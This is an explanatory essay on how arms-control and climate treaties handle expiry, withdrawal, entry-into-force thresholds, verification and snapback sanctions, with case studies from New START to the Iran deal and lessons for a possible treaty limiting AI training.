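START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, expired in December 2009 while the United States and Russia were negotiating its successor, New START. For the next 14 months, no treaty with verification measures limited their long-range nuclear weapons, though both governments said they would act in the spirit of START I. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), and it entered into force on 5 February 2011.

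Each country had seven years to come down to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both did so on time. To check this, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At some of these, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile of their choice. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile.

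Article XIV of New START set a ten-year term and let the parties extend the treaty by "no more than five years" (text in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). The first term was due to end on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as US president. Biden and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed on the full five years on 3 February. The Trump administration had wanted different terms, so the treaty might well have lapsed if the election had gone the other way. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government may lose office to a successor that may not honour what it signed. When a treaty reaches its end date, the successor can decline to renew it without breaking a promise.

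After 2021 the treaty could not be extended again without an amendment, which under Article XV had to go through the same procedures as the original treaty. In the United States this means a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia remained a party to the treaty and promised to keep to its limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The United States did not respond, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century, as The Independent's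 *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* noted.

The two sides don't seem to have raced in the treaty's final years, although the repeated game predicts that they would once no further extension was possible. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe it would. Neither side would have gained much by cheating, because the other could have added warheads too. Russia's suspension of the treaty doesn't fit the prediction either, since it came three years before the end and Putin tied it to the war. Still, without inspections each government had to take the other's warhead numbers partly on trust.

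The end date has not produced a new agreement either. Trump wants China to join any future treaty, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. According to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*, a White House official said in January that Trump would clarify his plans "on his own timeline". Russian and American negotiators reportedly discussed an informal deal to keep the limits for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal.

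On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. On 5 December Lavrov said he doubted that returning to the old treaties would be useful, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). He argued that if China's weapons count, so should those of America's allies Britain and France.

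The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. Such a promise would have no formal verification system.

An expiry date can make governments choose between renewing a treaty and losing it, but it cannot make them want a successor. Both governments wanted one in 2009, and they still needed 14 months beyond the deadline. In 2026 they disagreed even about who should take part.

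### Leaving before the end

Most arms treaties also let a party leave early. New START's clause is typical. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events in its notice, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. This test is much easier to meet than the one in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an unforeseen change that radically transforms a state's duties.

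| Treaty | Term | Notice required | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years | Japan, 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea, 1993 (reversed) and 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | None |
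| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three years | United States, twice |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to attack first and then block the retaliation. As Finke points out, it closely parallels a limit on AI training because both countries gave up a possible military advantage in a technology that was still developing. The treaty had no end date. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty kept the United States from protecting its people against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

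Moscow had warned in 1991 that it would regard US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START I. But Russia stayed in START I and signed a new treaty on offensive weapons in May 2002, although it abandoned START II, which had never entered into force. The United States thus faced few consequences for leaving. Its planned defences were far too small to stop Russia's arsenal, which probably explains much of Russia's restraint. A rival that expected to fall decisively behind might have reacted very differently.

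North Korea's use of the NPT's exit clause was more contested. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, and the three-month notice period allowed time for talks with the United States. After those talks, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, according to Finke, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 despite the dispute over its legal status.

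Three months is short compared with other treaties. Finke cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of notice periods in 86 agreements, in which four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer. A short notice period makes a long term less binding. New START lasted fifteen years, but at any time either country could have withdrawn on three months' notice by naming an extraordinary event. The requirement to name one did not stop the United States in 2001 or North Korea in 2003. A longer notice period would at least have given the other parties more time to respond, if the departing state kept to the limits until the period ended.

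## Duties that begin when a condition is met

The withdrawal clauses in arms treaties are loose triggers, because the state that wants to leave also decides whether an extraordinary event has occurred. A tighter trigger has five parts: a variable, such as a ship's tonnage; a level at which something has to happen; a body to certify that the variable has reached that level; the consequence; and a default rule that applies while the parties dispute the certification.

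The 1936 naval treaty, which replaced the Washington limits, shows why it matters who decides whether a condition has been met. The United States, Britain and France kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, but each could exceed it if a state outside the treaty built something larger. Tonnage is easy to define, but it was hard to verify because Japan was building the *Yamato* in secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was observing the limit. Japan refused, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They could do this without proof because the treaty let each party judge for itself whether the condition had been met. If the treaty had required proof, Japan could have held its rivals to 35,000 tons by refusing to answer.

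Drafters can guard against failures to report by treating missing data as if the threshold had been reached. Snapback clauses similarly reinstate penalties automatically unless a decision stops them.

Many triggers depend on participation, usually the number of states that have ratified the treaty. The official who keeps the treaty's records only has to count, so disputes are rare, but the count doesn't measure how close the danger is. A trigger based on a measured quantity can track the danger more closely if the parties agree on how to measure it and can get the figures. A trigger based on an expert finding can cover dangers that no single number measures, but experts may disagree or hesitate. Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The committee on the new coronavirus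 was divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. Confirmed cases rose from about 600 to nearly 8,000 that week.

A limit on AI that starts at a given amount of training compute would depend on a measurement. An "if-then commitment" starts when a model shows a dangerous capability, so it would usually depend on a finding instead.

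### The test ban and its 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains. These are the states that took part in the negotiations from 1994 to 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

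The treaty dates from September 1996 and is still not in force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. CTBTO (2026), the annual report of the organisation preparing to run the treaty, still calls its entry into force a central priority.

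The drafters included the list because a nuclear power that gave up testing while India or Pakistan remained free to test would have accepted a limit that its rivals had not. But this meant that from the start the treaty could not take effect without India, which had already said it could not go along with the text. One of India's main objections was to the entry-into-force provision, which it considered unprecedented, according to *History of the Treaty* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

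If a treaty names the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, each of them has a veto, because no other state's ratification can replace its own. Suppose each of the 44 named states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all 44 would ratify is $0.95^{44}$, or about 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%.

States' decisions on whether to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty are linked, which has made it harder to bring the treaty into force. The US Senate voted it down by 51 to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Other states have also tied their decisions to the American one. A state whose ratification is required loses little by waiting for another such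 state, since its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force anyway.

The treaty has been of some use despite the delay. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested in the 25 years after it opened for signature. But its on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". After thirty years, such a state could argue that the delay has released it.

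### Counting emissions or ratifications instead

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No particular country had to ratify. If a treaty requires a share $T$, a state or group can block it only if its own share exceeds $1-T$, which here is 45%.

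The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. No single country had a large enough share to block it alone. The United States had 36.1%, so when it rejected the Protocol in 2001, the others could still reach 55%, but only if Russia, with 17.4%, ratified. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. A share rule can thus give one state a veto later, if others drop out.

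The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers as the Kyoto Protocol but counted the whole world's emissions. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of them, joined on 3 September 2016. The agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after governments adopted it. Even together, the two countries could not formally have blocked it. The agreement also required less of its members than Kyoto did, since each state sets its own target, and this is probably much of the reason it took effect so quickly.

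Other treaties take effect after a set number of states have ratified them. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which had a threshold of 60 ratifications, entered into force in January 2026 (Glover 2026, *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Treaty*).

The first binding treaty on AI has a much lower threshold. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. It enters into force at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union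 on 15 May 2026. Four more parties must ratify it, and at least three of them must be Council members because the EU is not one.

No state can veto this convention, but it could also take effect without any state that matters much to AI. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and San Marino have all signed, and any four of them would now be enough. The duties are also light. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes how American officials pushed to cover only public uses of AI, while many European governments preferred wide participation to an ambitious text. The resulting convention exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses and does not cap training, and China is absent from it.

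A treaty that capped AI training would need both the United States and China, since either could make the cap pointless by staying out. Requiring both to join before the treaty takes effect would therefore give them little extra power to block it. Each further state required could also block the treaty, so a state should be added only if the treaty would be worthless without it. The treaty could instead take effect once its members together hold a given share of the world's computing power. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) notes that environmental agreements set minimums for both membership and contributions. But unlike emissions from 1990, which no longer change, computing power moves and grows quickly, so the parties would have to agree on a date and a method for counting it.

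### How a minimum can turn a dilemma into coordination

A minimum also protects the first states to join from taking on a burden that no other state accepts. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) classes such rules as provision-point mechanisms, another example of which is a fundraising appeal that returns every donation if it misses its target.

The economist Scott Barrett has worked out when this helps. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut is worth 0.3 to every country. A country that cuts alone loses 0.7, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains $10\times0.3-1=2$. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would do still better if the other nine cut and it did not.

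Now suppose a treaty takes effect only if all ten countries join. If nine have joined, the tenth gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, because the treaty then never takes effect. If fewer have joined, it loses nothing by signing. This condition turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country is willing to join if it expects the rest to join.

But the other nine might not give up if the tenth refused. They could each gain $9\times0.3-1=1.7$ by lowering the minimum and going ahead, while the tenth would gain 2.7 without taking part. The tenth can foresee this, so it has a reason to refuse. Barrett therefore requires that a treaty's members never want to rewrite it, no matter who has joined.

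Under that requirement, the number of members is the smallest whole number above $1/b$, where $b$ is what one cut is worth to each country. Here $1/0.3$ is about 3.3, so four countries join. Each gains 0.2. If one left, the other three would stop cutting, because they would lose 0.1 each by continuing. A fifth country would get 0.5 by joining but already gets 1.2 outside. The ten countries gain 8 in total, out of a possible 20. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's work, adds that even the members would rather be outsiders.

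*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that the number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem: three are sometimes too many, and 200 are sometimes not. An agreement between two AI powers could be one of the easier cases. Suppose each country loses 1 by restraining itself, and its restraint benefits each of the two by 0.6. Neither gains by restraining itself alone, but each gains 0.2 if both do. A rule that the treaty takes effect only once both have joined is then credible, because neither would go ahead without the other. The rule only gets them to join, however, and once the treaty is in force, either would gain by cheating if the other did not notice.

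The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders changes what a country gains by joining or staying out. The table shows these gains for a country whose decision doesn't affect whether the treaty operates, assuming that each country in the example loses 0.2 for every country on the other side of the ban.

| Other countries already in | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
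| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Without the ban, a country's payoff is always 0.7 higher if it stays out. With the ban, a country does better to join once seven others have, but the first few members lose heavily. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have joined, the early members avoid those losses, and the other two countries then do better to join as well. This minimum doesn't depend on an empty threat, because a country that refuses to be the eighth member is worse off even if the other seven go ahead without it.

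A minimum participation requirement alone works best when only a few countries matter or when each country gains a lot from the others' efforts. Otherwise, the treaty also needs a penalty for countries that stay out.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Sometimes the danger itself can be the penalty for not cooperating. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) considers a climate threshold beyond which disaster would follow. If countries know where the threshold is, and the loss from crossing it is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, each will do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

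Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. In each group, six players received €40 each and could pay some of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below its €120 target, each player had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

A treaty could have required each player to pay €20. If one player then left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The player who left would have to either pay the missing €36, keeping €4, or risk nearly everything, so no player would gain by leaving.

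Cooperation breaks down if the players do not know the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation, while uncertainty about the location of the threshold made it collapse. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to make cooperation collapse.

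In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while the others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

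The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. Suppose that the others are doing their share to reach the top of a range $w$ chips wide. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the €0.05 it would have returned. Holding it back also raises the chance of losing €15 by $1/w$. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

$$\frac{15}{w}\ \ge\ 0.95,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w\ \le\ 15.8.$$

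| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of ten | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range doubled to 20 chips, every group suffered the loss. Groups still contributed, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap, but too little to help.

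Nobody knows how much training compute, or which test result, separates a safe AI model from a catastrophic one. A treaty can still set an exact figure so that its parties know precisely what they have promised, but that figure alone would not deter breaches as the threshold in the laboratory did. Students who fell one chip short of 150 lost €15, whereas a developer that trained slightly above a treaty's cap might suffer nothing, because the danger could lie far beyond it, so the other parties would have to impose a penalty themselves.

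Under the formula, the dividing line moves outward as the loss grows, and with a loss of €95 even the range from 100 to 200 would fall inside it. Governments that feared a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war might therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty. But this depends on a known level of effort at which the risk drops to zero, such as 200 chips, and no government could say today how much restraint in AI would be perfectly safe. Barrett finds that uncertainty normally makes the expected damage change smoothly, which leaves countries no point to coordinate on.

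### From students to states

The students played only one round, whereas governments bargain for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, addressed this with a ten-round game in which groups of six could see each other's contributions after every round. With a known threshold of $120, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 90%. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, it was 42%, a much smaller drop than in the one-round game.

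Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, as the chance of success was 38%, compared with 42% without a warning. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, the chance was 61%, though with only ten groups the increase could be due to luck. Two of these ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, even though $22 from each player would have been enough. An alarming test result or accident could serve as a warning about AI, but this evidence suggests it would have to show quite precisely where the danger lies.

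The stakes were also tiny. A student decides alone, while a government answers to voters, companies and its armed forces. It is hard to say whether these differences would make governments more or less likely to cooperate than the students were. A more serious objection is that the students could not sign a binding agreement or punish anyone. States can do both, so the experiments show what happens when only fear of crossing the threshold keeps people cooperating, and tell us less about a treaty with penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion and point to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions as a model.

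Other differences make the AI case look harder than the experiment. The students knew that a threshold existed and had no reason to doubt the experimenter's figures. Governments may dispute whether any such danger exists, and a government that wants to keep training models has a motive to dispute it. A student saved at most €1 by holding back a chip, while a model just short of the danger level might be the most valuable one a developer could build.

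A limit on AI also differs from these games in that one player's extra effort can't make up for another's neglect. One developer's restraint can't undo another's reckless training run, so the limit is closer to a weakest-link game, in which the least careful player determines the result for everyone. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, apply that game to disease control. They point out that even identical players often fail to coordinate in experiments, and that when countries differ, they also face a problem of cooperation.

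## Enforcement by outside verifiers

When one party's breach can undo everyone else's restraint, the others need to know what each party is doing. An outside verifier, meaning a body other than the party being checked, can tell them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works in roughly this order:

1. A state declares its nuclear sites and materials.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They weigh uranium, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
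3. The agency's director general reports to a board of 35 governments.
4. The report starts the next stage of an agreement, such as the lifting of sanctions, or gives the other parties grounds to withhold it.

Inspectors can establish facts but can't compel anyone to act on them. The IAEA spent years investigating traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. Its board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but took until 9 September 2026 to report this to the UN Security Council. The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action the Council might take.

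A little arithmetic shows how far detection depends on enforcement. Let $G$ be what a state gains by cheating, $d$ the chance that the verifier detects it, $r$ the chance that other governments then respond, and $L$ the loss they inflict if they do. Cheating does not pay if

$$d\,r\,L\ \ge\ G.$$

If a state gains 10 by violating a treaty and loses 40 when governments respond, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it, provided governments always respond to violations they detect. If they respond half the time, the chance of detection must be 50%. If they respond one time in five, the expected loss is at most 8, so even certain detection won't deter the state. Better inspection raises the chance of detection, $d$, while the chance of a response, $r$, and the size of the loss, $L$, depend on governments.

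### How the Iran deal used dates and findings

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited the number of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. For 15 years Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which suits a power reactor (a bomb needs about 90%), and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

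These limits were meant to slow a breakout, which is a fast or secret move past an agreed limit. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb in two or three months. Under the deal, that would have taken about a year, and inspectors would probably have noticed early.

The implementation plan, in the European External Action Service's *Annex V*, combined fixed dates with findings by the agency.

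| Stage | What set it off | What was to follow | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 90 days after the Security Council endorsed the deal | The deal took effect and preparations began | 18 October 2015 |
| Implementation Day | IAEA verification that Iran had taken a list of steps | The UN, EU and United States lifted many sanctions | 16 January 2016 |
| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day, or an earlier IAEA conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use | More EU sanctions would end, and the US government would ask Congress to end others | 18 October 2023 |
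| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions had returned | The Security Council would drop the issue | 18 October 2025 (disputed) |

The Iran nuclear deal set no fixed date for Implementation Day. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* records that the first sanctions relief came the day the IAEA verified these steps. Tying relief to the agency's report solved a problem that a fixed date could not, because neither side wanted to act on the other's promise alone. Iran still had to move first, but it knew exactly what would trigger sanctions relief, and the other side did not have to take Iran's word that it had complied.

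The agency's finding mattered much less for Transition Day. It could bring the easing of restrictions forward, but the easing was due after eight years even without it. The IAEA never reached the required conclusion, and by October 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still lapsed on schedule. The Europeans kept their own sanctions past the scheduled date because Iran was no longer observing the limits.

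Changing "whichever is earlier" to "whichever is later" would have kept the restrictions in place until the agency was satisfied. But Iran would then have had no guarantee that the restrictions would ever end, since the agency can take many years to be satisfied.

### The reverse vote

The deal's snapback clause was designed to get around the veto. New sanctions normally need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Resolution 2231, with which the Council endorsed the deal, reversed the question. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, explain the procedure:

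- A participant notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by Iran.
- The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
- If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

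A single permanent member could now restore the sanctions by vetoing the relief, and any seven members could do so by declining to vote for it. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that others could later use the precedent to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept the procedure, and any of them could block a similar one in future.

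Lifting the sanctions had required a finding by the IAEA, but restoring them required only a participant's belief. Iran therefore could not delay or stop the restoration by keeping inspectors out. However, the result was easier to dispute because no neutral body had to confirm the grounds for it.

The clause could only restore all the UN sanctions at once. Iran had said in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. The penalty was therefore too heavy for a small breach and suited only one so serious that the other side was ready to lose the agreement.

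### A verified deal that a party left anyway

For more than two years the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. It also reported that in 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a liquid that some reactors use, and then brought its stock back down. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. The next day the agency again confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments.

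Verification could not have resolved Trump's objections to the Iran nuclear deal. He disliked its end dates and complained that it did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Inspectors could have reported perfect compliance for years without changing any of that. The law did not prevent him from leaving either. The US government called the deal a "non-binding political arrangement" in a 2020 letter to the United Nations. A treaty might have required notice, but the United States left the ABM Treaty after giving only six months' notice.

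The deal's enforcement was also one-sided. The IAEA checked Iran's compliance, but no comparable body checked whether Iran received the promised economic benefits, and the snapback mechanism could penalize only Iran. When the United States left, Iran's only real means of retaliation was to stop complying.

Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment in July 2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 20% and then to 60%, and it stopped applying the deal's extra inspection rules. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if enriched further. In 2023 a Pentagon official had estimated that Iran needed about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb, though building a weapon would take longer. The snapback procedure took 30 days, so by that estimate Iran could have made the material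 before the penalty meant to deter it took effect.

### The snapback of 2025

The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving. It argued that Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant and that its withdrawal could not change this. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president took no action. Iran's Foreign Ministry now says the Council confirmed that the United States had no standing, but the Council never voted on the question.

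Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim to use snapback because they had stayed in the deal. But CP24's *Germany, France, U.K. likely to start process of reimposing UN sanctions* (2025) noted that their right to use it would expire in October 2025. Any later attempt to restore the sanctions would face a Russian or Chinese veto. The three countries gave notice on 28 August. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they said they would spend the 30 days seeking an agreement to extend the deadline. Their conditions were that Iran resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium and return to serious negotiations.

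The threat had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. Ten days later a resolution to continue the relief failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for an extension by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of the following day. In November, after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, Iran declared the inspection agreement void. The return of sanctions had removed the reason to make concessions that the threat had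 given Iran.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argues on behalf of the three governments that the Europeans had stopped meeting their own commitments and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, the notice had no effect, and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October as planned. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification.

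The wording favours Britain, since paragraph 11 makes the process depend on what a participant "believes". The other side relies on the more general principle that a state which has broken a bargain should not be able to enforce it. No court has ruled on the dispute, and the Council can't settle it because its permanent members are on both sides.

### Sanctions on paper

The reverse vote prevented Russia and China from blocking the return of the sanctions, but carrying them out requires further decisions that they can block. The Council's sanctions committee needs a chair and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, reports that the two countries rejected candidates for the panel and opposed an update to the sanctions list. In September 2026 the committee still had no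 chair, and Russia's ambassador said his country would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

The dispute has also kept the Council from agreeing on who should lead its other subsidiary bodies. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council* (2026) reported in August that the deadlock had lasted a record eight months. Western governments apply the sanctions anyway, so the sanctions still do Iran some harm. A stronger snapback clause would also have provided for the chair, the experts and their budget in advance, so that nobody could block them later.

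Verification has largely broken down. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, one day after the board found Iran non-compliant, and the United States joined in. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025), but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A memorandum signed in June gave the United States and Iran until 17 August to negotiate a nuclear agreement, but they missed that date (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). The talks were still deadlocked at the start of December (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

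The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't say how much of Iran's enriched uranium survived. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement in November that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026). Iran remains a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to accept inspections regardless of what happened to the 2015 deal.

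### Disarmament in Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland, a verifier succeeded after paramilitary groups had missed a target date for disarming. About 3,500 people died there in three decades of conflict, most of them killed by these groups. In the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, political parties promised to use any influence they had to get the groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on the agreement. Voters approved it on 22 May 1998, so the target date was 22 May 2000.

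The promise did not bind the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the largest group, because the IRA was not a party to the agreement. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, was a party, but it could say it had tried its best whatever the IRA did.

An independent commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, was set up in 1997 to oversee disarmament, but it could not punish the IRA. At the end of January 2000 it reported that the IRA had not told it when disarmament would begin. The report led unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, to threaten to stop sharing power with Sinn Féin, and led Britain to suspend the new regional government on 11 February.

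In early May the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably" beyond use. The two-year target passed later that month without the IRA giving up any weapons, and the regional government returned at the end of the month. The British and Irish governments moved the date to June 2001, but the IRA missed that too and first destroyed weapons in October 2001.

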